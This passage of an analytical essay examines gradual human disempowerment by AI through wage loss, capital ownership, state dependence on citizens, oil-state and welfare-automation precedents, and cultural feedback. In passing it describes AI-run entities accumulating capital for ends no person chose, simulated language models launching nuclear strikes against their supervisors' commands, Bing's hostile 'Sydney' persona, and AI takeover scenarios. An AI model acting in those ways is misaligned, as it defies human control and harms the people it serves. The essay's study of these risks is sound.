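3. If AI systems earn more than that anyway, governments can tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people.
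4. People don't need to be good investors, because AI can invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money today.

Davidson's reply depends mostly on its first premise. Competition pushes companies to let AI make decisions, but Davidson sees no reason why it would push them to let AI keep the profits. An owner could compete just as well by telling an AI to make as much money as possible, leaving it alone and collecting the proceeds. The fourth premise requires AI that does not sabotage its clients, so the reply assumes that AI is not badly misaligned. Davidson also concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects the end of wages to concentrate economic power among some people and doubts that everyone would lose it.

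Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, compares humanity's position to that of retirees, who no longer work but in many cases live comfortably on savings, investments and government benefits. He also points out that the rest of society could easily take what any one person owns, yet most people don't live in fear of this because the law protects them. Barnett thinks the law could also protect people living among more capable AI systems.

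The comparison leaves out what happens to a retiree's share of the economy. Suppose that people own 90% of capital, AI-run entities own 10%, and both earn 10% a year because they get equally good advice. People spend four percentage points of that return on living expenses and reinvest six, while the AI-run entities reinvest everything. After about 59 years, the entities own half of all capital without any theft, even though people are about 30 times as rich as at the start. This cannot happen if AI-run entities own nothing to begin with, which is again Davidson's first premise.

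### Why owners might lose out

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed enormous investment, so they should have been ideally placed to benefit. But within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, in many countries without violence.

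Millidge thinks landowners lost out partly because their wealth was in farmland, while the best returns now came from factories and railways, many of which belonged to newcomers. In theory, landowners could have bought a share of everything, as index fund investors try to do today. But an index of established companies misses the new firms where most of the growth happens, and some of these firms grow so fast on their own profits that they hardly need outside investors. Landowners also could not tell how much a factory site was worth to an industrialist, so they could not charge enough rent to capture the gains.

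Small losses of this kind compound. If owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they have about half left after 69 rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Millidge believes that incumbents have usually lost far more than 1%. However, this calculation holds only if nothing flows back to the original owners. If a tax returned 5% of the newcomers' share to them each round, their share would settle at 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%.

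A more basic limitation of this history as evidence about AI is that the aristocrats lost their position to other people, the industrialists who owned the machines. The precedent suggests that today's rich could lose their position to a new group of rich people. It applies to humanity as a whole only if the newcomers are AI systems that keep what they earn, which Millidge assumes and Davidson disputes.

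Millidge also makes an argument that does not need that assumption. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more about the business and care more about any one decision. If AI ran the companies faster than people could follow, people might legally own everything but direct very little of it. In a reply to Davidson, Jan Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a lot of say over customs revenue and could spend it themselves, but today the king has almost none. Another participant in the discussion objected that kings did not lose their power through a subtle drift, since one was executed and others gave way because they had seen what could happen.

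Kulveit also argues that living on property makes people more dependent on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others, replied that wages limit the damage when the state fails to protect property. A worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is also a good answer to Barnett, because retirees have no wages to fall back on. Whether a state would keep protecting people whose work it no longer needs is a political question.

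Duvenaud pointed out that, even with a clever AI adviser, most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But these legal restrictions would keep out most AI systems too. They benefit the few people who are allowed to invest, so they are better evidence for power concentration than for a transfer of wealth to machines.

### What the dispute turns on

Suppose that labour's share of income has fallen to 5% and capital receives the other 95%. In Korinek and Suh's model this happens some time after wages collapse, once there are 19 units of capital for every unit of labour. Let *f* be the fraction of capital income that AI-run entities direct for purposes no person chose. An AI that invests a client's money as the client wishes does not count. People then command

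5% + 95% × (1 − f)

of all income. If AI-run entities direct a tenth of capital income, people command 90.5%. If they direct half, people command 52.5%, and people become the minority once *f* exceeds about 53%. Wages limit this loss today. With labour's share at 60%, people would still command 80% of income if AI-run entities directed half of capital income, and could never become the minority. Once wages are nearly gone, almost everything depends on *f*. Davidson in effect expects *f* to stay near zero, while Millidge expects it to rise towards one over decades or centuries.

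The totals don't show how unequally people own capital. The bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of wealth, the top tenth hold 59% and the top thousandth hold 15%, according to Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026). The next table assumes that capital income is divided in the same proportions as wealth and that everyone earns the same wage, which overstates the bottom half's income.

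| Labour's share of income | Capital income directed by AI-run entities | All people command | Top tenth | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 30% | 31% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 57% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% | 90.5% | 51% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 52.5% | 29% | 4% |

Nearly all the damage to the bottom half comes from lost wages. Their share falls from 31% to 5% even if AI-run entities direct nothing, and hardly changes when the entities direct half of capital income. The top tenth would nearly double its share in the second row and has a lot to lose in the fourth. So the argument between Davidson and Millidge matters a great deal for humanity's future, but the two outcomes would be much the same for a family without investments.

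That family might not be poorer in absolute terms if the economy grew enough. For the bottom half to have as much income as before, the economy would have to grow almost sixfold, which would take about 11 years at 18% a year but nearly 90 years at 2%. Growth would not restore the bottom half's influence, though, and it would not help if land and energy prices rose faster than their income.

The position of people who own nothing might also become permanent. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the argument that equally good AI advisers would give everyone the same rate of return. Because nobody could get rich by working or founding a company, today's inequality would then last indefinitely. Millidge instead expects a rapid turnover of owners, but neither outcome would offer much to people who start with nothing.

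### The labour market in late 2026

Barr said in November that there had so far been "relatively little displacement" of workers, and even evidence that AI had added jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). But Barr also saw signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors, especially the work of younger and less experienced people. In July, Barr had cited evidence that AI may have made it harder for young workers to enter some occupations.

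AI is probably not the main cause of the record-low labour share, so the record is less direct support for Kulveit and colleagues than it appears. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the decline is decades old and that the economist Gregory Daco argues even the recent productivity gains predate AI. Productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). This measures output per hour, not total output, but an economy growing at anywhere near 18% a year would show a much larger rise.

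These figures are only weak evidence against the scenario. Korinek and Suh expect a healthy labour market, with rising wages, at the start of both the business-as-usual scenario and the one in which AI takes over every task within 20 years. The labour share slips a little even under business as usual, so a small decline would not show which scenario is under way.

Changes in the kinds of work left for people would be better evidence. If full automation were approaching, displaced workers would find fewer kinds of work that AI could not soon do equally well, and pay would start to fall even in those. Growth would also speed up. A long period in which AI kept improving while people kept moving into new, well-paid work would count against the scenario. Four years after ChatGPT, weak hiring of young people in a few sectors is not enough evidence to settle the question.

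### Taxes, shares and limits on what AI can own

A tax on AI earnings would have a large effect if governments could collect it. If AI-run entities directed half of capital income, taxing their earnings at 50% and paying the revenue to people would raise the share of income that people control from 52.5% to about 76%. But people would depend on the government to renew the tax and the payments every year.

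To reduce that dependence, Davidson suggests that the government use revenue from AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income without annual redistribution. If everyone had an equal stake in a fund that owned 30% of all capital, and ownership of the rest stayed as unequal as it is now, the bottom half would receive about 19% of income, compared with 5% in the second row of the table above. The fund would have to be very large, and it would be easiest to build before people lose their wages and bargaining power. It would also need to be able to invest in fast-growing private companies, or it would suffer the dilution that Millidge describes.

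Other measures are meant to keep wages up. Korinek and Suh found that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judging and the priesthood, even after machines could do that work. Slowing automation could also bring workers large gains, but the economy would lose a growing fraction of its potential output. A country that did this alone might fall behind others, much like a firm that keeps people in charge while its rival delegates to machines.

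Millidge wants to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially from emerging. Ordinary AI agents that do tasks for people would remain legal. Millidge thinks companies have little economic reason to build fully independent agents, so a ban should do little economic harm, but warns that economic pressure could still create them by gradually making agents more autonomous. Davidson would want a human to ultimately own any company run entirely by AI, unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

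*Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes nearly the reverse, giving AI agents the right to own themselves and make contracts, and gradually bringing them into the legal system. One attraction is that an AI with legal rights might have less reason to resist human control. But the agents could then save and invest for themselves, so Davidson's first premise would no longer hold, and people would have to rely on taxes and on reinvesting their own returns.

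A ban on AI property would be easier to enforce than most of these measures, because courts and banks already check who owns what. It would do less to address Millidge's worry that ownership will be separated from control. A company could comply by naming a human shareholder who collects the dividends but doesn't know what the company does. To keep *f* low, the law would also have to require that someone be able to understand and change the company's decisions, which raises all the difficulties of supervision again.

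## How citizens lose leverage over the state

Taxing AI companies or giving everyone a stake in a public fund would protect people only if governments kept these policies after people stopped earning wages. Governments now have practical reasons to look after their people, because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. Automation could weaken these reasons just as people came to rely on the state for income.

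### Why states need their people

Voters can remove a government, but states also depend on citizens for work, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's studies of how European states formed. Tilly argued that rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects' money and service. A state that needs educated workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and about two generations later both were democracies.

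Even a dictator needs cooperation. Most people pay taxes and obey the law without an officer watching them, and no state has enough police to force everybody at once. Officials can choose to accept a late form or overlook a small offence, and soldiers can refuse an order. When hardliners seized power in Moscow in August 1991, they wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

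This dependence protects citizens only weakly. North Korea needs its people's labour and oppresses them anyway. Votes also protect people. Pensioners in rich democracies no longer work or fight, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials, many of them their own children, who would object if the government stopped holding elections. Nobody knows how well votes would protect a population that had no other leverage.

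### What automation changes

Suppose a general strike stops all paid work for a month. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from workers, through taxes on their pay and on what they buy, loses about 6.7% of a year's revenue. If automated companies supply most of the revenue and workers only 10%, the same strike costs the government about 0.8%, so it can ignore the strikers' demands with little financial loss.

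Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call a broader version of this problem the *intelligence curse*. They argue that governments and companies invest in people either because people earn them money or because people can threaten their hold on power. If AI does the work, schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves by making people more productive. They expect parents to still prefer human teachers, but a government needs a reason to pay those teachers, and parents would have no wages to pay them with.

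They also suggest a way to check whether this is happening. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If company taxes rose to similar shares while taxes on workers shrank, governments would be losing a financial reason to care about workers. That is a useful warning sign, although a government could also raise company taxes to pay for better public services.

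According to Kulveit and colleagues, police and soldiers restrain a government because it can't badly mistreat the part of the population it recruits them from, and because individual officers may refuse orders. Machines could weaken both restraints. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 full-time staff and a great many informants to watch 16 million people. Software that listens to calls and reads messages might need only a few hundred technicians. With good enough surveillance, a government could also break up a protest before it became large enough to matter.

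This assumes that the machines obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which language models played decision-makers and sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. The scenarios were artificial, but a ruler might reasonably hesitate to replace a disloyal general with a system like that. Even if the machines obeyed, the engineers who maintain them would have some leverage. But there would be far fewer engineers than soldiers, and a ruler could find it easier to buy their loyalty.

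In the legal system, AI could draft laws, interpret them and eventually decide cases. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the law would become too complex for people to understand without AI. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they might ask AI what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means. Automated enforcement would also remove the officials who can see when a rule makes no sense in a particular case.

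Governments have good reasons to delegate defence and administration to AI systems. These systems can apply a policy consistently, and if they remain under control they don't take bribes or build up a rival base of power. Countries that rely on people for this work may also fall behind those that don't. In *relative* disempowerment, the milder outcome, crime falls and public services improve while elections matter less and less. In *absolute* disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance or a security risk.

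### What oil states show

The intelligence curse takes its name from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to suffer from bad government, slow growth or war. A *rentier state* lives largely on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. No state has ever lived on income from AI, so oil states provide the closest test of whether governments neglect people whose work they don't need.

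*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule in data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, both inside and outside the Middle East. Ross tested three explanations. The first is that oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support with public spending. The second is that it pays for police and soldiers. The third is that an economy can grow on oil without the social changes, such as better education, that tend to produce democracy. All three have counterparts in an economy that runs on AI.

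The link between taxes and democracy is less certain than the slogan "no taxation without representation" implies. Ross cites John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who found that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts but hardly any demands for democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this idea in 2011, finding no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, because comparing oil states with other countries can mislead. Oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, and bad government might itself make a country dependent on oil.

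Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s but wrong about the years since. In the earlier period, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry in a wave that peaked between 1973 and 1976. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it, or five times the rate if only larger producers count as oil states.

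The result held wherever Andersen and Ross placed the break between 1982 and 1990, so it is less likely to be the kind of false pattern researchers can find when they split their data after seeing it. Their reply also fits the theory well, because oil made little difference to politics until the money reached the government.

Later evidence mostly supports them. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) describes a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. It also reports that since 1960 no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic. Short-term rises in oil income seem to have no consistent effect, so the damage probably comes from years of high revenue. A field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, which examined the mechanism more directly, found that they monitored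 their officials more closely when public money was presented as taxes, but not when it was presented as a windfall.

The evidence about existing democracies is much weaker. Some of the work Ross reviews found that oil makes democracies more stable, some found no effect, and some found harm only where institutions were already poor. Caselli and Tesei found that windfalls made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic, but had almost no political effect in deeply entrenched ones and none in democracies. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that scholars have used the term for several claims, not all of them consistent with each other. There is good evidence that oil helps dictators survive, but not that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

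If revenue from AI works like revenue from oil, Norway's citizens have less reason to worry than Saudi Arabia's. Norway was a stable democracy with competent officials before it found oil, and it has since built a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and both countries still need people to staff their courts, police and armies. Advanced AI might remove all of these kinds of dependence on citizens at once, which no oil state has done, so Norway's success is only limited reassurance.

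AI could also be less of a curse than oil, because its profits may be harder to tax. An oilfield can't move abroad, and oil often sells for far more than it costs to extract. AI companies can move some of their operations to countries with lower taxes, and competition may push their profits down. If the companies kept the profits, the government would resemble an oil state before the 1970s, when the curse was weak. People would then have more to fear from the companies' power than from a rich and independent state.

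Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor dictatorships in the 1970s, and both later earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to the threat of revolt, since rulers who fear one have a reason to share the wealth. A government with automated police and thorough surveillance would have less to fear from a revolt, and so less reason to share.

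### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Governments have already harmed many people by automating parts of their administration. Two of the worst cases happened in rich democracies, and neither involved anything like the AI of 2026.

In Australia, a scheme known as Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Centrelink, the welfare agency, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match, the system often spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The system would divide the $26,000 by 26 fortnights and infer an income of $1,000 in each, so the person would appear to have hidden $13,000 while claiming benefits.

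Staff had previously checked such discrepancies, often by asking employers. From 2016 the government largely dropped this step and left it to the person to disprove the debt. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Families told an official inquiry about relatives who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

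People could ask for a review, but many no longer had payslips from years earlier, and some never saw the letters because Centrelink had sent them to old addresses. Some appeals succeeded. From early 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in court, where it might have lost publicly. Because the tribunal did not publish them, Centrelink went on using averaging against everyone else.

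The scheme ended after legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that one woman's debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. By then, journalists, campaigners and senators had been criticising the scheme for almost three years. A class action won compensation, and a new government set up a royal commission, which concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

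From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications for childcare benefits its staff should examine. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff could not see why the model had flagged a case. If they found a mistake, even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they could demand the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them affordable repayment plans. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

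These parents also had a right of appeal, but the authority withheld documents they needed. The highest administrative court upheld the authority's all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. By then the national ombudsman had criticised the authority, a lawyer had spent years fighting for the parents, and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL had exposed what was happening. Two members of parliament kept pressing ministers for answers. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

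In the Dutch scandal, automation chose the targets, but Parliament and officials made the harsh decisions and judges approved them, so it is a poor example of machines replacing human judgement. Automation contributed more directly to the harm in Australia, because employees who had to check each case could never have issued so many false debts.

Both cases also count against the idea that people are safe only while the state needs their work. Welfare claimants have very little economic leverage, but courts, journalists and parliaments eventually stopped the abuse. Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues' argument can reply that the judges, reporters and voters who stopped it were people the state needed. It also helped that a lawyer could explain in a few minutes what was wrong with averaging. An error inside a large AI model would be much harder to show a court.

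### Governments and armies in 2025 and 2026

Governments have kept automating since these scandals. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help draft and revise its laws. That September, Albania's prime minister named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised corruption-free tenders. Diella's title does not show how much the system decides, but the promise matches one incentive Kulveit and colleagues describe, the wish for officials who can't be bribed.

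Armies have a stronger reason to delegate, because a slow decision can lose a battle. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American military strategy that uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy includes plans to integrate nuclear command communications. These plans do not let AI decide whether to launch, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But a commander who sees only what the software selects judges less independently than the chain of command implies. Fujimoto and Benz include gradual disempowerment among the risks that arms control should address.

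The United States is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance the use of autonomous and robotic systems across its armed forces. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the command should begin work in late 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covers guidance that the project's leaders issued two months after the defence secretary proposed the command. The plans show that the Pentagon takes autonomous weapons seriously, but they don't specify how often a person will still approve attacks.

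International rules are developing more slowly. At UN talks in November 2026, countries agreed to hold further discussions aimed at developing new rules on autonomous weapons within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement left the question open. The talks concern weapons in armed conflict, so even a strong treaty might not cover the police and surveillance systems that a government uses on its own people.

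### Does formal power last?

If elections continued and ministers signed every order, but AI systems wrote the laws, ran the agencies and advised the ministers, people would hold all the formal power. Jan Kulveit and his critics disagree about whether people would still govern, and they argue the point using the example of kings.

Kulveit gives the example of the British monarch, who decides very little even though officials do a great deal in the monarch's name. No bill becomes law without royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Kulveit thinks the people at the top of large institutions already serve the institution more than they direct it, and expects an institution's AI systems to serve it too. If the government's AI serves the state as a whole, ministers could end up approving whatever the AI proposes. If it serves one person, such as the president, the country becomes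 a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects officials and citizens to resist. Tom Davidson, who thinks leaders would keep their power as long as AI is aligned, asks why ministers wouldn't notice the problem and change the AI's goals.

Other critics, including one responding to an argument about customs revenue, say that kings did not lose power gradually. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649. James II fled in 1688, and his successors accepted tighter limits on the crown. The American colonies broke away, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power peacefully. On this view, the real parallel would be a violent AI takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in the others, rather than gradual disempowerment.

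The critics are mostly right about the history, although some of the change was quiet. George I stopped attending cabinet meetings around 1717, and ministers got used to deciding without him. But the revolts are not reassuring for citizens. Charles I had ruled without Parliament for 11 years when he recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. That need gave Parliament the leverage to resist him. Citizens of an automated state would hold a formal title, as kings did, but the government would need very little from them.

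The comparison with monarchy is less useful for understanding ministers. Kings lost power to people who wanted it and organised to take it. An AI system that wants nothing for itself would not press ministers to give way, so they would have to lose control through habit, ignorance or competition with other countries. The monarchy shows that formal and real power can remain separate for centuries, but it only partly explains how ministers would lose real power while keeping formal power.

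### Keeping some leverage

Robodebt shows that for a right of appeal to work, an agency that loses a case should have to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position or challenge it in a higher court. It should also have to prove a debt before collecting it. Under such rules, the first tribunal decisions of 2017 could have ended the scheme more than two years earlier.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, objects that people need expertise and standing to challenge a decision, and that delegation erodes both. In Sahoo's simulations, the loss of human capacity becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with appeals and similar safeguards. These figures come from assumed equations and are not a forecast. The objection still has force, since the Australian test cases depended on lawyers who knew welfare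 law well enough to see that the agency's letters had it wrong. Sahoo would give long-term institutions protected budgets and reserve some major decisions for people, even where that is inefficient.

Governments could also keep people in enforcement and give them a legal right to refuse unlawful orders. An illegal order is more likely to be exposed if it requires many people. If each officer has an independent 1% chance of refusing a plainly illegal order and exposing it, an order that requires 500 officers has a 99% chance of coming to light, compared with 5% for one that requires five. Real officers influence one another, so the true difference could be smaller. Officers can also be cruel, prejudiced or corrupt, and the Dutch officials seldom used their discretion to help. Automation bias would make officers even less likely to overrule a machine.

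A government could instead require its AI systems to refuse illegal orders. This might work better than relying on frightened conscripts, but a ruler could change software more easily than a soldier's conscience. Courts or parliament would therefore have to control changes to the systems and be able to check for secret ones.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates to represent individual citizens. Someone who received a Robodebt letter could have asked one to reconstruct old pay records, find the error and file an appeal that evening. It could also have found thousands of others with the same problem. Delegates could read draft laws and tell people how a change would affect them, which no voter has time to work out for every bill.

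Such a delegate would have to serve the citizen rather than the company or government that supplied it, and people would need a way to check that it did. It would be much better at helping people use existing rights than at replacing lost leverage. A delegate can write an excellent appeal, but a government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their obedience may ignore it.

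## How the losses could reinforce one another, and what pushes back

A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or obedience might still care what they think of it, and people who have lost their wages can still influence one another. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat culture as a third system that people could lose control of, alongside the economy and the state. By culture they mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media.

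### Ideas that no longer need people

Until now, every idea has needed people to keep it alive. Useful ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because the people who adopted them did well. Harmful ones could also spread, by force or by exploiting people's weaknesses, but the harm was limited because customs that ruined a community disappeared when the community lost out to its rivals. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members must be celibate, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century, and only a handful remain.

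AI could weaken this limit because it can also produce ideas, select them and pass them on. An ideology that left its followers poor, lonely or childless could keep gaining new ones if software went on promoting it. Kulveit and colleagues think that even a thoroughly anti-human ideology might then last long enough to do all the harm it could. AI could also test huge numbers of variations to find the ideas that spread best, leaving people less time to learn which ones to distrust. Tom Davidson disputes much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but calls its argument about this limit "a great point".

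The paper's early example is "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Its messages were moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data for later models. Models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

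Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm. People spread it at every stage because users and journalists found it fascinating. Companies now usually adjust their chatbots to keep it from appearing. Sydney is good evidence that models can preserve a pattern nobody designed, but it doesn't show that such a pattern can spread without human interest.

Machines already supply a lot of content and company. In November 2025 the music service Deezer was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, roughly a third of new uploads, but such songs made up only about 0.5% of listening. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to as a friend or character. About half used one regularly, but most users spent more time with real friends.

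People can become attached to machines that don't talk. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes an experiment in which Nozawa and colleagues (2026) gave children home robots that could not speak but offered warmth and touch. The children bonded with the robots within days and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Nobody has yet shown that such bonds replace human ones in the long run.

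Kulveit and colleagues expect people to use AI more in this way because it offers patience and affection that many can't easily get from other people. Once someone's friends and coworkers rely on it, avoiding it could also mean missing much of what they share.

### What people choose and what they learn to want

Davidson replies that even if AI produces most culture, people will decide what succeeds as long as they have most of the money. The Deezer figures support this, since listeners mostly ignored the machine-made songs. Davidson also expects people to notice that those who fall for manipulative entertainment do badly in life, and to copy those who flourish.

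Jan Kulveit answers that this treats people's preferences as fixed, as economists often do. Culture largely forms those preferences, so anyone who produces most of it also influences what people choose. His example is political discussion on the social network X. He says anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, often by people with hardly any money, influence the American right and even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than they are.

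Davidson objects that people will own the AI systems that make culture and can tell them what to make. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, points out that people already produce clickbait for money. A company that competes for attention will direct its AI to make whatever attracts the most of it, even if its shareholders wouldn't want their own children to see the result.

Another participant in the discussion is more hopeful and gives the example of the court of Louis XVI. The courtiers read Voltaire, whose ideas threatened them, because no writer on their side was nearly as witty. If AI made wit easy to produce, a group with only 1% of the resources might produce material as engaging as everyone else's, and people could choose the ideas that suited them. However, this protects people only if their tastes are still their own, which Kulveit doubts.

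Davidson hopes that people will copy those who flourish, but this also works best when bad habits have visible consequences. Today, someone who watches videos all night may lose their job. In an economy where nobody has a job to lose, that person might seem to be doing as well as anyone else.

### How one loss could cause another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the three systems would keep each other in check, as governments do when they regulate companies or as public opinion does when it restrains governments.

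The influence that the economy, government and culture have on one another can repair harm to people as well as cause it. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence both the law and attitudes to smoking, but doctors and governments later used both against the companies. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. This reversal took half a century and unusually clear evidence of harm.

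Using one system to correct another can also just move the problem. Suppose AI replaces a worker who earned $4,000 a month, and the government pays the same amount as a benefit. The family can buy as much as before, but the state now has more power over it. The worker could look for another employer if the first one treated them badly, whereas the family now depends on a single payer that could threaten to stop the money. The state also has less reason to care about the family, because it no longer receives the taxes it needed from the worker.

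Shifting the burden onto other systems has similar drawbacks. A government that filters harmful AI content also gains power over what citizens learn about it. Giving voters more power over the state would help with that, but also make the state more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate voters. A family without wages would still be better off with benefits than without them, but these risks are a reason to give people a legal right to the money, or a share in a fund, so that officials can't easily withhold it.

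The last reason is that similar incentives act on all three systems. An employer wants lower costs, a government wants to keep up with its rivals, and a lonely person wants someone to talk to. People in general could lose influence even if none of them wants that. The incentives also encourage people to use influence in one system to gain it in another. For instance, AI companies have a financial interest in weaker regulation, and people with AI partners have a personal interest in making such relationships respectable.

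One of the paper's authors told Davidson that feedback between the economy and culture could easily work against people. Davidson answered that the paper had not made clear why three systems that serve people fairly well today would not keep one another doing so. If influence between the systems is neutral, it can amplify improvements as well as losses. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends mostly on the shared incentives, which would have to push all three systems in a bad direction at once.

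### An illustrative model

An example with invented numbers shows why the strength of these connections matters. Suppose people lose 10% of their influence over the economy, and any loss of influence over the economy or the state causes a loss half as large in the other. The first loss reduces people's influence over the state by 5%, which reduces their influence over the economy by another 2.5%, and so on. In total, they lose 13.3% of their influence over the economy, a third more than the initial loss.

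If a loss in one system causes a loss *k* times as large in the other, and the same happens in reverse, the first system's total loss grows to 1/(1 − *k*²) times its initial loss, as long as *k* is below 1.

| Strength of the connection (*k*) | Total loss in the economy | Total loss in the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| 0.9 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 1 | Grows until no influence is left | Grows until no influence is left |

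If *k* is 0.9, the first loss grows more than fivefold, and at 1 the formula gives no limit. Nobody has measured *k*, so two people who agree about every mechanism could still expect very different futures if one puts it at 0.7 and the other at 1. If culture is added as a third system and each system passes its losses on to both of the others, the losses have no limit once *k* reaches 0.5.

The connections may not be equally strong in both directions. Suppose each unit of economic loss causes 1.5 units of political loss, but each unit of political loss causes only 0.4 units of economic loss. Each full round of feedback is then 0.6 times the size of the last, and the initial loss levels off at 2.5 times its original size. Cutting either connection completely would end the feedback, however strong the other was. Sahoo proposes "firewalls" of this kind, such as restrictions on companies' political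 speech, controls on the movement of capital, and cultural institutions that govern themselves.

Resistance could have a large effect too. If *k* is 0.9 but people manage to undo a third of each further loss before it spreads, the effective strength is 0.6, and the original 10% grows to 15.6% instead of 52.6%. But resistance might become harder as people lose influence. The model also leaves out time. Voters would have several elections in which to respond if each round took 20 years, but possibly none if it took a few months.

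### What the gradual scenarios leave out

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes the danger worse. He criticises both Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating technology as the main cause of change and society as mostly passive. He thinks they leave out several ways people could change the course of events.

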